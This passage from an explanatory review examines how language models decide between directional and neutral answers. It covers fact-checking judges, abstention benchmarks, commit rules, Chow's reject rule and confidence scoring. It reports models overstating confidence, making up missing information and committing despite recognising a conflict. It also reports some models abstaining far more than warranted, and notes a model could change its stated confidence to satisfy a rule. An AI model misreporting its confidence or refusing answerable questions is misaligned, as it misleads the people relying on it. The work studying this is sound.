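Each percentage is the share of claims on which the judge took a side although the dataset's label was non-directional. The ranking of the models changed between samples, with gpt-oss-120b doing worst on one and best on the other. An open model's verdicts can also depend on which company hosts it. With the same prompt, gpt-oss-120b returned a different verdict on 22% of the claims when Xu used another provider.

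The second column shows the effect of the prompt. Xu's standard prompt strongly favours "conflicting". It lists four situations that call for the label, forbids replacing it with "refutes", and gives three worked examples that all end in "conflicting". With a neutral prompt that only names and briefly explains the four verdicts, the newer models took a side on 59 to 64% of the conflicting claims. A developer's prompt that just adds "neutral" to a list of options is closer to this second prompt.

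An intermediate version of the prompt kept the definition of "conflicting" and the ban on replacing it, but dropped the four situations and the examples. GPT-5.6 Terra's error rate did not change, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose by only about three points. The two open models got clearly worse, with Mistral Small 4's error rate rising from 21% to 47%. For the stronger models, the definition and the ban seem to account for most of the full prompt's benefit.

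Xu reports in one passage that judges mislabeled fewer one-sided claims as "conflicting" under the neutral wording, but in another that they mislabeled fewer under the detailed prompt. The first is more plausible, because a judge that uses "conflicting" less often on mixed evidence will probably also use it less often elsewhere. The two prompts differed by 2 to 15 of these errors per judge, compared with 23 to 57 conflicting claims on which the detailed prompt prevented a directional verdict.

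The judges also committed to a direction when the evidence was missing. The rates in the third column are rough because AVeriTeC has only 35 such claims, but they are of the same order as those for conflicting claims. Xu points out that the two errors need different remedies. A better search may find the missing evidence, but it can't help when the judge already has evidence for both sides.

### How confident were the judges when they were wrong?

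The panel's reported rates imply that it gave 113 directional verdicts on the AVeriTeC sample. Of these, 78 were correct, 28 were on claims with conflicting evidence, 6 were on claims without enough evidence, and 1 was in the wrong direction. The panel was very good at telling support from refutation, but 34 of its 35 directional errors came from choosing a direction when neither was correct.

The panel's confidence mostly reflected its ability to judge the direction of one-sided claims, where its directional verdicts had a calibration error of 0.07. Its average confidence was 0.933 on correct directional verdicts and 0.902 on the 28 conflicting claims where it wrongly took a side. The difference is statistically clear but small, and 24 of the 28 errors had a confidence of at least 0.85.

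The prompt may have contributed to this, because it does not define the "confidence" between 0 and 1 that the judge must give after its verdict. A judge could honestly report 0.9 for "refutes" over "supports" even if the probability that "refutes" is the correct label out of all four is much lower.

A threshold of 0.90 would have stopped 12 of the 28 errors, along with 13 of the 78 correct verdicts. On VitaminC-Mixed, which has 100 conflicting and 100 one-sided claims, the panel's results at different thresholds were:

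| Threshold | Sides taken on conflicting claims | Correct verdicts on one-sided claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 74 |
| 0.85 | 30 | 72 |
| 0.90 | 26 | 66 |
| 0.95 | 6 | 41 |

A threshold of 0.85 removes none of the errors on conflicting claims, though it removes five other wrong verdicts and two correct ones. A threshold of 0.95 removes most of the errors, but also 33 of the 74 correct verdicts. No threshold that Xu tested separated the errors from the correct verdicts. The confidence still has some value, because thresholds of 0.90 and above removed a larger share of the errors than of the correct verdicts.

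Xu measured this more directly by pooling 344 directional verdicts from the three panel members and predicting which ones concerned conflicting claims. The members' confidence predicted this with an AUROC of 0.69. A separate check, in which a model splits the claim into parts and classifies the evidence for each, reached 0.72. Combining the two reached 0.78, so the evidence check evidently adds information that the confidence lacks. But the check is too crude to replace the judge, because it also found mixed evidence in 21 of the 100 one-sided AVeriTeC claims.

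The problem could easily go unnoticed in ordinary calibration statistics. More than half of Xu's AVeriTeC claims are conflicting, compared with 38 of the 500 in the dataset's development set. If the panel's error rates carried over to those 500 claims, about 5% of its roughly 350 directional verdicts would be wrong, so an average confidence of around 0.93 would look about right. Yet about seven of those verdicts would be on conflicting claims, and all of them would be wrong despite an average confidence of 0.90.

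### Recognising a conflict and deciding anyway

The judges may have missed the conflict, or they may have been able to detect it and chosen a side anyway. To find out, Xu showed each of the four newer models the same claim and evidence in a new conversation, without its earlier verdict. Xu asked whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and required the model to quote a passage for each.

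GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. They reported a conflict in only 7.5% and 11.6% of the one-sided claims they had judged correctly, so they were not simply agreeing with the question. The check did not work for the two open models, which confirmed a conflict in only 56% and 54% of the claims they had themselves labelled conflicting, below the 70% minimum Xu had set in advance.

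The question directs the model's attention to the two sides, so a correct reply doesn't prove that the model used the conflict when it chose its verdict. In a second experiment that tests this more directly, Xu had the models list the evidence for and against the claim, then give a verdict with that list available. GPT-5.6 Terra still took a side on 27 conflicting claims, and in 18 of them its own list included evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 took a side on 33, and its list included evidence for the other side in 23.

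Making the list reduced the errors. GPT-5.6 Terra took a side on 18% of the conflicting claims instead of 29%. But it also labeled one-sided evidence "conflicting" in 20% of cases instead of 9%, so part of the improvement came from using that label more often.

Token probabilities did not help identify conflicting claims. In 279 verdicts from gpt-oss-120b, the probability of the chosen verdict word never fell below 0.99998. On the 57 conflicting claims where the model took a side, "conflicting" was not among the twenty most likely tokens. As with reasoning models, the text written before the verdict had already determined the verdict.

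Xu does not test why judges avoid the non-directional labels, but mentions Kalai and colleagues' explanation that training rewards a lucky guess more than an admission of uncertainty.

The study's main weakness is that the meaning of "conflicting" is unclear. Xu, the sole author, relied on the datasets' labels for all the error rates. A planned human review stopped after a trial round in which two people labelled 20 claims. One labelled three claims as conflicting and the other labelled two, with no overlap. Another reading found that 9 of the 20 claims were too vague to be clearly true or false. Some of the judges' "errors" may therefore be defensible readings of the evidence. The jump under neutral wording and the models' recognition of conflicts in their own errors are less affected, because each compares a model with itself.

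Earlier work found a similar gap between recognising a problem and acting on it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as asked. For example, a model is asked how much of a drug to give a dog when the prescription is per kilogram, but isn't told the dog's weight. The model should ask for the weight or explain why it can't give a dose.

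Kirichenko and colleagues measured the effect of reasoning training by comparing two reasoning models with the models they had been trained from. On questions that called for abstention, the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but still gave a definite final answer, and they sometimes made up the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly describes reasoning models as having an internal understanding of whether a problem is solvable but failing to abstain.

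These results are from GPT-4o, o1 and other models of that generation. The grading was imperfect, since the model that identified abstentions agreed with human annotators 88% of the time. A system prompt describing when not to answer increased abstention without adding many unnecessary abstentions, much as Xu's detailed prompt increased the use of "conflicting".

### Too many neutral answers

The opposite error is to give a neutral answer or abstain when the model could have given a correct definite answer. This was uncommon in AbstentionBench, where abstentions were usually justified. Some newer models abstain far more often than the models tested there.

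*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models on 194 multiple-choice questions about findings from Arctic research. Every question had four substantive options, one of them correct, and a fifth, "I abstain from answering". A second version of each question replaced the correct option with a wrong one, so abstaining was the only right response. Each model answered both versions three times at high reasoning effort.

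When the correct answer was available, abstention ranged from 0.0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra. The two Gemini models abstained on about 6% of the questions, and the three Claude models on 36 to 48%. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically clear for only two models, ChatGPT Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points).

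How often a model abstains therefore depends much more on the model than on whether a correct answer is available. To get the 63% for ChatGPT Astra, Wilcox and colleagues counted every abstention as false if the correct option was on the list, even when the model didn't know which option was correct. The questions concern specific findings from individual papers that the models weren't shown, so abstaining may often have been sensible.

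ChatGPT Astra's overall score of 54%, the highest of the eight models, supports this. The score counts both correct answers and justified abstentions. Combined with the model's abstention rates, it implies that when the correct option was available, about nine in ten of the answers the model gave were right. The model abstained often, but it seems to have chosen well which questions to answer.

It was much worse at detecting that the correct option was missing. It answered only 37% of the questions in the first version, so removing the correct option could have raised its abstention rate by at most 37 points. The rate rose by 11 points, and the model still picked an option on about a quarter of the questions that had no correct one. The same model can therefore abstain too much by one measure and commit too readily by another.

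Language models wrote the study's questions and checked the options against the papers, so some questions may have flaws that a human expert would catch. The study recorded only the chosen options, so it doesn't show whether the tested models abstained when their confidence was low.

An abstention rate is hard to interpret without the accuracy. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), small open models answered medical multiple-choice questions with and without an option to abstain. Phi-4-mini abstained on at most 1% of the questions, while Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, abstained on up to 37%. In the 37% case, Qwen's accuracy fell from 22% without the option to 14% with it. If the 14% counts abstentions as wrong answers, Qwen was right on about 23% of the questions it did answer, which is hardly better than its 22% without the option.

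Training can make a model answer or abstain far too often. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) found that most model families answer when they should abstain more often than they abstain when they should answer. It also reports results from training Llama 3.1 8B on different mixtures of answers and abstentions. With no answering examples, the model wrongly abstained in 80 to 85% of cases on two sets of questions. With only answering examples, it wrongly answered in more than 99%. An even mixture reduced both errors to between 10 and 18%. Whether a model answers "neutral" may therefore partly reflect its training, which is a reason to measure both errors before adding a rule that forces a direction.

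The same trade-off appears in Xu's data. The panel with the strongly worded prompt answered "conflicting" on 17 of the 100 one-sided claims in AVeriTeC. A rule that forced a direction might correct many of those 17, because the panel rarely chose the wrong side. But it would also force a direction on the 116 claims that the panel had correctly labelled conflicting. Whether the rule improves accuracy depends on how often the evidence is mixed in the cases the system will handle.

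### Buy, sell or hold

Investment decisions add a difficulty because the model may already be biased for or against the company. In *Your AI, Not Your View*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave six models invented news about 427 large US companies. Each prompt contained as many reasons to expect a 5% rise as a 5% fall, and the model had to choose "buy" or "sell". They repeated this ten times per company in random order.

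The prompt did not allow "hold", which would be the natural answer with evidence this balanced. Lee and colleagues measured how one-sided the ten decisions were, from 0 for an even split to 1 for ten the same. Nine decisions one way and one the other would score 0.8, and ten coin tosses would score about 0.25 on average. Depending on the sector, GPT-4.1 scored between 0.34 and 0.48 and DeepSeek-V3 between 0.63 and 0.84.

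They also calculated the entropy of the models' probabilities for "buy" and "sell", which is 1 when both are 50% and about 0.08 when they are 99% and 1%. On balanced evidence, GPT-4.1's entropy was high, which is correct because the evidence favoured neither side. DeepSeek-V3's was very low, so it was confident in a direction that the evidence in the prompt did not support. When most of the evidence opposed the side a model tended to favour, GPT-4.1 became more certain and DeepSeek-V3 became less certain. GPT-4.1's confidence followed the balance of the evidence, while DeepSeek-V3's seems to have depended on whether the evidence agreed with its existing preference.

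These confidences come from the token probabilities of two models that are no longer current. The news was artificial, and a reasoning model could just add up the stated percentages. Still, the experiment shows that a confident "buy" can come from what a model already associates with a company. A rule that required a direction at high confidence would not have filtered out that preference.

*Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) reuses the balanced test but gives each score a sign, positive for more buying and negative for more selling. Averaging these scores over many companies can hide strong preferences. A model that always buys half of the companies and always sells the other half averages zero, as does a model that is undecided about all of them. This version also allows only "buy" and "sell", so neither study can measure how often a model would hold.

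In the Hu and Zhao study, models could rate a company as bullish, neutral or bearish after reading one of 8,868 analyst reports. The analysts had rated 72% of the companies bullish, 27% neutral and 0.3% bearish. Labels based on the stocks' later returns were 30% bullish, 40% neutral and 30% bearish.

When Hu and Zhao removed the sentence with the analyst's rating, the models still mostly arrived at the same rating. GPT-5 agreed with the analyst 87% of the time, so it must have rated more than half of the companies bullish. Here the evidence suggests too many directional answers, nearly all on one side, rather than too much neutrality. The reports themselves are a likely cause, since an analyst who recommends a stock mostly writes about reasons to buy it.

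With the analyst's rating included, the models' ratings matched the return-based labels about 33% of the time. A program that answered "neutral" for every company would have scored 40%, because the labelling method ranks stocks by return and puts about 40% of them in the neutral group. The program would score lower if that group were narrower, so the comparison depends partly on the labelling method.

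## What does a commit rule require, and where should its threshold lie?

A developer who thinks that a model takes sides too easily, or stays neutral too often, can add a rule that ties the answer to the stated confidence. A may-commit rule reads "give a directional answer only if your confidence is at least 70". A must-commit rule reads "if your confidence is at least 70, give a directional answer". The sentences sound alike, but they exclude different outputs:

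| Output | May-commit rule at 70 | Must-commit rule at 70 |
|---|---|---|
| up, 82 | allowed | allowed |
| up, 55 | excluded | allowed |
| neutral, 82 | allowed | excluded |
| neutral, 55 | allowed | allowed |

The must-commit rule, "commit to a direction if your confidence is 70 or above", excludes only neutral answers at 70 or above. It is therefore equivalent to "answer neutral only if your confidence is below 70". Both wordings allow "up, 55", so the rule doesn't prevent weakly supported calls. A developer who adds it for that purpose has confused "commit if" with "commit only if".

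The words "at least" matter too, because models mostly state round numbers. In the earlier example of 100 answers, a gate that requires a stated confidence of at least 80 lets through 80 answers, while one that requires more than 80 lets through 30.

A model that would otherwise answer "neutral, 82" can satisfy the must-commit rule in two ways. It can answer "up, 82", which is presumably what the developer wanted, or "neutral, 69", which changes only the number. The absence of neutral answers at 70 or above is therefore no evidence that the model has become more decisive or more accurate. Always answering "up, 99" satisfies both rules, as does always answering "neutral, 10".

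Running the same cases with and without the rule can distinguish the two ways. If the share of directional answers stays the same but many confidences move to just below 70, the rule has changed the stated confidences rather than the decisions.

### Four repairs for "neutral, 82"

Software can check every reply against the must-commit rule, but it also has to handle replies that break the rule. It can ask the model again, replace the label, replace the number, or pass the case to a person.

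Which of these makes sense depends on what the 82 refers to. If it is the confidence in the label "neutral", the model might give 82% to a flat session, 11% to a rise and 7% to a fall, and the reply is consistent. If it is the probability of a rise, the label and the number conflict.

Asking again leaves both the label and the number to the model. But a second prompt that points out the broken rule pushes the model to change something, so the new reply is not an independent judgment of the stock. Repeating the request until the reply complies also produces directional answers by chance. Suppose each new reply names a direction 20% of the time, lowers the number 30% of the time and repeats the conflict the other 50%. After enough repetitions, 40% of these cases end with a direction, twice the rate in a single reply. If the software keeps only the last reply, nobody can later tell which cases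 were asked again.

Replacing the label requires a direction, and "neutral, 82" doesn't contain one. The code could get it from a second question that allows only "up" or "down", or from the model's probabilities for the labels. Either way, the 82 may not apply to the new label. If 82% was the model's probability of a flat session, the output "up, 82" overstates its probability of a rise by 71 percentage points. This repair makes every output comply, but it hides the low probability the model gave each direction.

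In *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a survey of methods for multi-step problems, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that forcing an answer is probably the wrong remedy when a model is confident about ambiguous input. They say this hypothesis still needs testing, but it fits Xu's fact-checking results, since a claim with conflicting evidence has no correct direction for the code to insert.

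Replacing the number, say with 69, makes the output comply with the rule without changing any decision, so it cannot cause a bad trade. But it ruins the confidence data. Answers that the model gave at anything from 70 to 100 all end up at 69, and a later recalibration would use a number that the code invented. The developer also can't work out afterwards what effect a threshold of 80 would have had.

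Passing a case to a person preserves both parts of the model's reply, if the software shows them. It also takes time, and the model's error rate on the cases it commits to, its selective error, can understate the error rate of the whole process. Suppose the model commits on 80 of 100 cases and gets 20 of those 80 wrong, while a reviewer decides the remaining 20 and gets 8 wrong. The selective error is 25%, but the whole process is wrong in 28% of cases.

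With any of the four repairs, the software can store the original reply next to the final output and count the conflicts. If, for example, a fifth of the neutral answers come with a confidence of 70 or more, the prompt probably doesn't make clear what the confidence number refers to, and rewriting the prompt will do more good than repairing the replies.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

The threshold of 70 has been arbitrary so far. A better one follows from what a wrong answer costs compared with what a right one gains. Let a directional answer gain 1 if it is right and lose L if it is wrong, and let a neutral answer earn 0. If the directional answer is right with probability p, its expected value is

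p − L(1 − p) = p(1 + L) − L.

If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong answer loses L points, the expected score from answering is at least zero when the probability of being right, p, is at least L/(1 + L). For L = 3 the threshold is 0.75, because at that probability an average of three in four answers are right and gain 3 points in total, while the one wrong answer loses 3. The threshold is 0.50 for L = 1, 0.90 for L = 9, and 0.99 for L = 99.

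Solving the formula for L gives L = t/(1 − t), so a threshold of 70% suits a task in which an error loses about 2.3 times what a right answer gains. Someone who chooses 90% because it sounds safe has in effect decided that the loss is nine times the gain.

The threshold can be low when a wrong decision loses only slightly more than a correct one gains. Suppose a stock will move 1% up or down, and a trade costs 0.1% in fees and spreads. A correct call then earns 0.9% and a wrong one loses 1.1%, so L, the ratio of loss to gain, is about 1.22 and the threshold is 0.55. If a help desk loses nine times as much on a misrouted message as it saves on a correctly routed one, its threshold is 0.90.

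When code replaces a label, the value of committing depends on what the 82% referred to. With L = 3, committing to "up" is worth 0.82 − 3 × 0.18 = 0.28 if 82% was the probability of a rise. If 82% was the probability of a flat session and the probability of a rise was 11%, the same output is worth 0.11 − 3 × 0.89 = −2.56.

The derivation assumes that a neutral answer has the same value in every case. This fits a trader who does nothing, but in fact checking, "conflicting" is a verdict that can be right or wrong. If every right verdict gains 1 and every wrong one loses L, the best choice is the most probable label, whatever the value of L. A label with a probability above 50% is always the most probable one, so a must-commit rule that sets a threshold above 50% on the probability of a direction would not change that choice.

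### When staying neutral has a cost

A neutral answer may cost something too. A message that the software doesn't route has to wait for an employee, and a decision that misses a deadline may lead to a penalty. If staying neutral costs k, its value is −k, and committing is at least as good when p(1 + L) − L ≥ −k. The threshold becomes

p ≥ (L − k)/(1 + L).

With L = 3, a k of 0.2 lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.70, and a k of 1 lowers it to 0.50. If k is as large as L, the threshold is zero and the system should always commit.

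The comparison already includes the profit that a neutral answer misses, because committing has a positive expected value whenever p is above L/(1 + L). Adding that profit to k counts it twice and sets the threshold too low.

If "up" and "down" are the only possible outcomes, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.50. Staying neutral is therefore never the better choice when the threshold is 0.50 or lower, which happens when k ≥ (L − 1)/2. For L = 3, this means k ≥ 1. If the stock can also stay flat, both directions may have probabilities well below 0.50, and a neutral answer can still be best.

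A system may also have a better alternative than staying neutral. Cai and colleagues describe a controller that can commit, abstain, verify a result or return to an earlier step, and that chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. If the best alternative has an expected gain of V, the threshold for committing is (L + V)/(1 + L). Suppose a reviewer always names a direction and is right 95% of the time, and each review reduces the gain by 0.2. With L = 3, the review is worth 0.95 − 3 × 0.05 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the model should commit on its own only when its probability of being right is at least 90%. Committing to an "up" with a true probability of 82% is worth 0.28, so that case should go to the reviewer.

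### When is a must-commit rule justified?

The threshold that follows from the costs, t*, is (L − k)/(1 + L) when the alternative is a neutral answer. A must-commit rule with threshold t requires a direction whenever confidence is at least t. If confidence is the true probability that the direction is right, and t is at least t*, each of these commitments is worth at least as much as staying neutral. If t is below t*, the rule also requires commitments when confidence is at least t but below t*, where staying neutral would have been better.

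A may-commit rule is safe when its threshold is at or below t*, the opposite side from a must-commit rule, because it then stops only commitments that weren't worth making. A higher threshold also stops some good ones. With L = 3 and no penalty for staying neutral, a may-commit rule at 70 stops no good commitments but allows some bad ones, while a must-commit rule at 70 requires some bad ones.

A must-commit rule can be useful even when neutrality carries no penalty (k = 0). With L = 3, a direction with a 90% probability of being right has an expected value of 0.6, which the model gives up by staying neutral. But the rule can help only if the model would otherwise stay neutral in such cases. The rule also needs a stated confidence that refers to the direction and is close to the true success rate at and above the threshold. Without such a number, t* is little help in setting the rule's threshold.

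The best policy combines both rules at the same threshold, t*, and gives a directional answer if and only if the probability is at least t*. Committing is worth more than staying neutral above t*, less below it, and the same at exactly t*.

Using two different thresholds causes problems when a model's confidence falls between them. If a prompt allows directional answers only at 80 or above and neutral answers only below 60, a model with a confidence of 70 has no permitted answer unless it states a different number. If the prompt allows directional answers from 60 and requires them from 80, the model can choose freely between 60 and 80. That freedom is useful only if the model bases its choice on information that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

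The combined rule uses only the stated probability to decide whether the output is directional. The prompt can ask for the likelier direction and the probability that it comes true, counting flat sessions as failures, and the code can output "neutral" whenever that probability is below t*. This prevents replies like "neutral, 82", but the model can no longer choose "neutral" itself, which may be a loss if it uses that label to report conflicting evidence.

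### From Chow's rule to selective classification

Engineers worked out this kind of rule long before language models existed. Chow (1957) assigned weights to a character-reading machine's errors, rejections (declining to name a character) and correct recognitions, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rejection rule and how the error rate and the rejection rate depend on each other.

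In the usual modern form of Chow's rule, an error has a loss of 1, a rejection has a loss of c and a correct answer has no loss. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule for any number of classes: the classifier rejects if the highest class probability is at most 1 − c, and otherwise chooses the most probable class. This threshold matches the one from the gains and losses above. A wrong answer is 1 + L worse than a right one, and a neutral answer is 1 + k worse, so c is the ratio (1 + k)/(1 + L), and 1 − c is (L − k)/(1 + L). Chow's c therefore includes the missed gain, which k leaves out. With L = 3 and k = 0, c is 0.25.

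With two classes, the rule rejects when the probability falls in a middle band. In the example in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), where c = 0.2, the system says "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, "no" if it is below 0.2, and rejects in between. The decision depends only on where the probability lies relative to these limits, so 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to "yes".

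Chow (1970) also points out that one can calculate the error rate directly from the rejection rates, because a case exactly at the threshold has a known chance, c, of being wrong. At a threshold of 0.75, rejecting four more cases at the threshold removes, on average, one error and three correct answers. Adding up such steps gives the error rate without any labelled cases, but only if the probabilities are exact. Comparing this predicted error rate with the observed one therefore tests a language model's calibration.

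*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines a selective classifier as a pair (f, g), where f predicts a class and g determines whether to accept that prediction. A reply such as "neutral, 82" is a problem because it mixes the two. The label already withholds a direction, and the number is then used in a gate to determine again whether to withhold one.

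El-Yaniv and Wiener mainly studied problems without noise, where some rule in a known set classifies every case correctly. To avoid all errors, their system rejects any case on which the rules that fit the training data disagree. They note that this method does not use a threshold on a confidence score, and that no other method with zero error can accept more cases. So a threshold is best in Chow's setting, where the probabilities are known, but not in every setting.

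A developer often can't put a figure on L or k. The developer can instead set a target for the selective error and maximise coverage, or set a target for coverage and minimise the selective error, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) instead limits how many cases of each class the system may reject, which matters if a wrong "sell" costs more than a wrong "buy". If the losses are known, each direction gets its own threshold, such as 0.75 for "buy" with L = 3 and 0.83 for "sell" with L = 5.

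An error target and a threshold based on the loss from a wrong answer can lead to different decisions, because the target applies to the average of the accepted cases and the threshold applies to each case separately. In the example of 100 answers, a selective error limit of 35% allows the gate to accept every answer with a stated confidence of 80 or above, since 26 of those 80 answers (32.5%) are wrong. But the 50 answers at exactly 80 are right only 60% of the time, and with L = 3, accepting them loses 30 in total. The average meets the target only because the answers at 90 are more accurate.

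### When a stated 0.90 is really 0.60

Chow's rule needs the true probabilities. With L = 3, a direction with a stated probability of 0.90 appears to be worth 0.90 − 3 × 0.10 = +0.6. If such directions are right only 60% of the time, the real value is 0.60 − 3 × 0.40 = −0.6. Over 100 such decisions, the developer expects to gain 60 but loses 60 on average. At a threshold of 0.75, a may-commit rule allows these decisions and a must-commit rule requires them.

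Overstating the probability of being right raises the calculated expected value of each decision by (1 + L) times the overstatement, which here is 4 × 0.30 = 1.2. If L were 9, the same overstatement would raise it by 3.0. Tasks where errors do the most harm therefore need the most accurate probabilities. They also have the highest thresholds, where a model's stated confidence may have very little room to vary.

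Miscalibration leads to a wrong decision only when the stated and true probabilities lie on different sides of the threshold. If a stated 0.95 is really 0.80, the developer overestimates the profit, but committing is still right at a threshold of 0.75. Understatement can do as much damage as overstatement. If a stated 0.60 is really 0.90, the developer gives up 0.6 per decision under a may-commit rule at 0.75, and a must-commit rule does not prevent this.

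With L = 3, the threshold is 0.75, so a gate on stated confidence accepts the answers at 80 and 90 from the set of 100. Of these, 54 are right and 26 wrong, for a total of 54 − 78 = −24. After recalibration, only the answers originally at 90 pass, because 80% of them are right, and the total rises to 24 − 18 = +6. Staying neutral on all 100 would score 0, so applying the correct threshold to miscalibrated confidence is worse here than never committing.

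Wang and colleagues found something similar with real models. Their penalty for a wrong answer corresponds to L, and they tested having code apply the optimal threshold to the stated confidences instead of letting the models decide. Their largest penalties, 10 and above, give thresholds of 0.91 and higher. On Humanity's Last Exam, the code raised the average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, from −0.52 to −0.17 for Gemini 3 Flash and from −0.69 to −0.004 for GPT-5-nano. All ten models improved but still scored below zero, the score a program would get by never answering.

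The models on their own answered nearly every question, so the improvement came from the may-commit half of the combined rule, which withholds answers with confidence below the threshold. The must-commit half had almost no abstentions to correct, so these results can't show whether it would help.

Wang and colleagues also measure regret, the expected value lost by choosing the worse of answering and abstaining. When a model answers with confidence below the threshold, or abstains with confidence above it, its regret is (1 + L) times the gap between the two. The formula uses the model's stated confidence, so a model that commits at a stated 0.90 with L = 3 has zero regret even if its true probability of being correct is 0.60 and it loses an average of 0.6 per decision. Low regret therefore shows that the decisions fit the stated confidence, but not whether they gain value on average.

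In pattern recognition, *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. The paper proposed a separate threshold for each class and reported better results on remote-sensing images from several sensors. A market model could similarly use a higher threshold for "up" than for "down" if its "up" predictions are more overconfident. Recalibrating each direction separately would have much the same effect, and both methods need enough labelled cases in each direction.

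### Averaging over all thresholds

A company that offers a model to many customers doesn't know how harmful a wrong answer would be to each of them. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Large Language Model Confidence* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for this situation, the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS). The Conference on Language Modeling accepted the paper in July under the title *BAS*.

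For a customer with threshold t, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) and an abstention earns 0. This is the earlier scheme with L = t/(1 − t), so the best policy is to answer when the probability of being right is at least t. The score assumes that software answers whenever the stated confidence s is at least t, and it averages the result over all thresholds between 0 and 1. An answer with confidence s therefore counts for every customer whose threshold is at or below s. If it is right, its score is

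∫₀ˢ 1 dt = s,

and if it is wrong, its score is

−∫₀ˢ t/(1 − t) dt = s + ln(1 − s).

A model's BAS is the average score over all its answers. A wrong answer scores −0.32 at a stated confidence of 60%, −1.40 at 90% and −3.62 at 99%. A right answer scores at most 1.

Under this score, the best strategy is to state the true probability of being right. If an answer is right with probability p, its expected score at stated confidence s is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). The slope with respect to s is 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s), which is positive below s = p, zero at s = p and negative above it. With p = 0.60, stating 60% earns 0.23 on average, while stating 90% earns −0.02, slightly less than the score for never answering.

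Wu and colleagues tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which are no longer among the strongest. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, the larger models scored above zero. On the free-text version of SimpleQA, all twelve scored below zero, so an average customer would have done better ignoring them. On AIME, a mathematics competition, GPT-4o answered 11.7% correctly and scored −5.06, while OpenAI's open model GPT-oss answered 75% correctly and scored 0.57.

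BAS can separate models that look alike on other measures. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and the medium-sized Mistral model had calibration errors of 0.68 and 0.69 and were almost equally good at ranking their answers. Llama's BAS was lower, at −2.97 compared with −1.26 for Mistral, because more of Llama's wrong answers had a confidence close to 100%. Log loss, an older measure that also penalizes confident errors logarithmically, was highly correlated with BAS across the models and benchmarks, so BAS may add little to it when comparing current models.

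When the prompt required three candidate answers with a probability for each, and the software used the most probable one, Llama's score rose from −2.97 to −0.25, while accuracy hardly changed. Recalibration with isotonic regression raised Llama's score to 0.02 and GPT-4o-mini's from −3.86 to 0.001. For one model that Wu and colleagues examined more closely, 50 to 100 labelled answers were enough for most of the gain, but 25 or fewer gave much worse results.

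A model that never answers scores zero, so recalibration stopped the losses on SimpleQA but added almost no value. A model that is right on 20% of the questions and states 20% confidence every time would also score 0.02, even though it couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

The size of a very negative score is also partly arbitrary. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so Wu and colleagues treat a stated 100% as 99.99%. A wrong answer at 100% then scores −8.2, but it would score −12.8 if they had used 99.9999%. For models that often state 100%, the differences between scores depend heavily on this choice.

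Weighting every threshold equally is also a choice. It puts half of the weight on thresholds below 0.50, where the penalty for an error is smaller than the reward for a right answer, and only a tenth on thresholds above 0.90. Wu and colleagues offer a weighted version for uses where errors do serious harm. Reporting confidence honestly is still the best strategy under that version, as long as every threshold has some weight.

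A developer who knows the penalty for a wrong answer doesn't need the average. With L = 3, a wrong answer loses 3 whether the model stated 80% or 99% confidence, but its BAS is −0.81 at 80% and −3.62 at 99%. The developer can instead measure the total gain or loss at a threshold of 0.75, using labelled cases like those the system will handle.

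## Do models follow a confidence rule, and can training make them?

A developer can enforce a confidence threshold in code or in the prompt. In the first case, the model answers and states its confidence, and software compares that number with the threshold. In the second, the developer tells the model the rule, or the penalties it is based on, and the model makes the comparison itself. Software applies the threshold the same way every time, but a model may ignore the rule, follow it loosely, or change its stated confidence to fit it.

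### Penalties without a threshold

Wang and colleagues gave their ten models the scoring rule but no confidence threshold. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer carried a penalty of up to 100 points. To score well, a model had to work out for itself that it should answer only when at least 91% confident if the penalty was 10, and at least 99% confident if it was 100.

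The models' stated confidence stayed flat as the penalty rose, which is correct because the penalty doesn't affect the chance that an answer is right. But the models also kept answering nearly all the questions, when they should have answered fewer.

Wang and colleagues also counted how often a model's decision matched the best decision given its own stated confidence. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5-nano's decisions matched 57% of the time across all penalties, but only 0.5% of the time at penalties of 10 and above. Its stated confidence averaged about 68%, so it should almost always have abstained at those penalties, but it almost always answered. The matches at low penalties don't show that the model was following the scoring rule, because a model that always answers would usually match there too.

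A second prompt told the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer, and to abstain if they were "not confident enough", but this changed almost nothing. Wang and colleagues conclude that the habit of answering is too ingrained for simple prompting to override. The prompts' wording may have contributed to this result, since both asked for the model's "best answer" and neither defined "confident enough".

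On the two easier benchmarks, too, the scores mostly improved when code applied the optimal threshold to the stated confidences. These are the averages for penalties of 10 and above, divided by 1 plus the penalty to make them comparable:

| Model | GPQA Diamond, model decides | GPQA Diamond, code decides | GSM8K, model decides | GSM8K, code decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.063 | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.030 |
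| GPT-5-mini | −0.181 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.022 |
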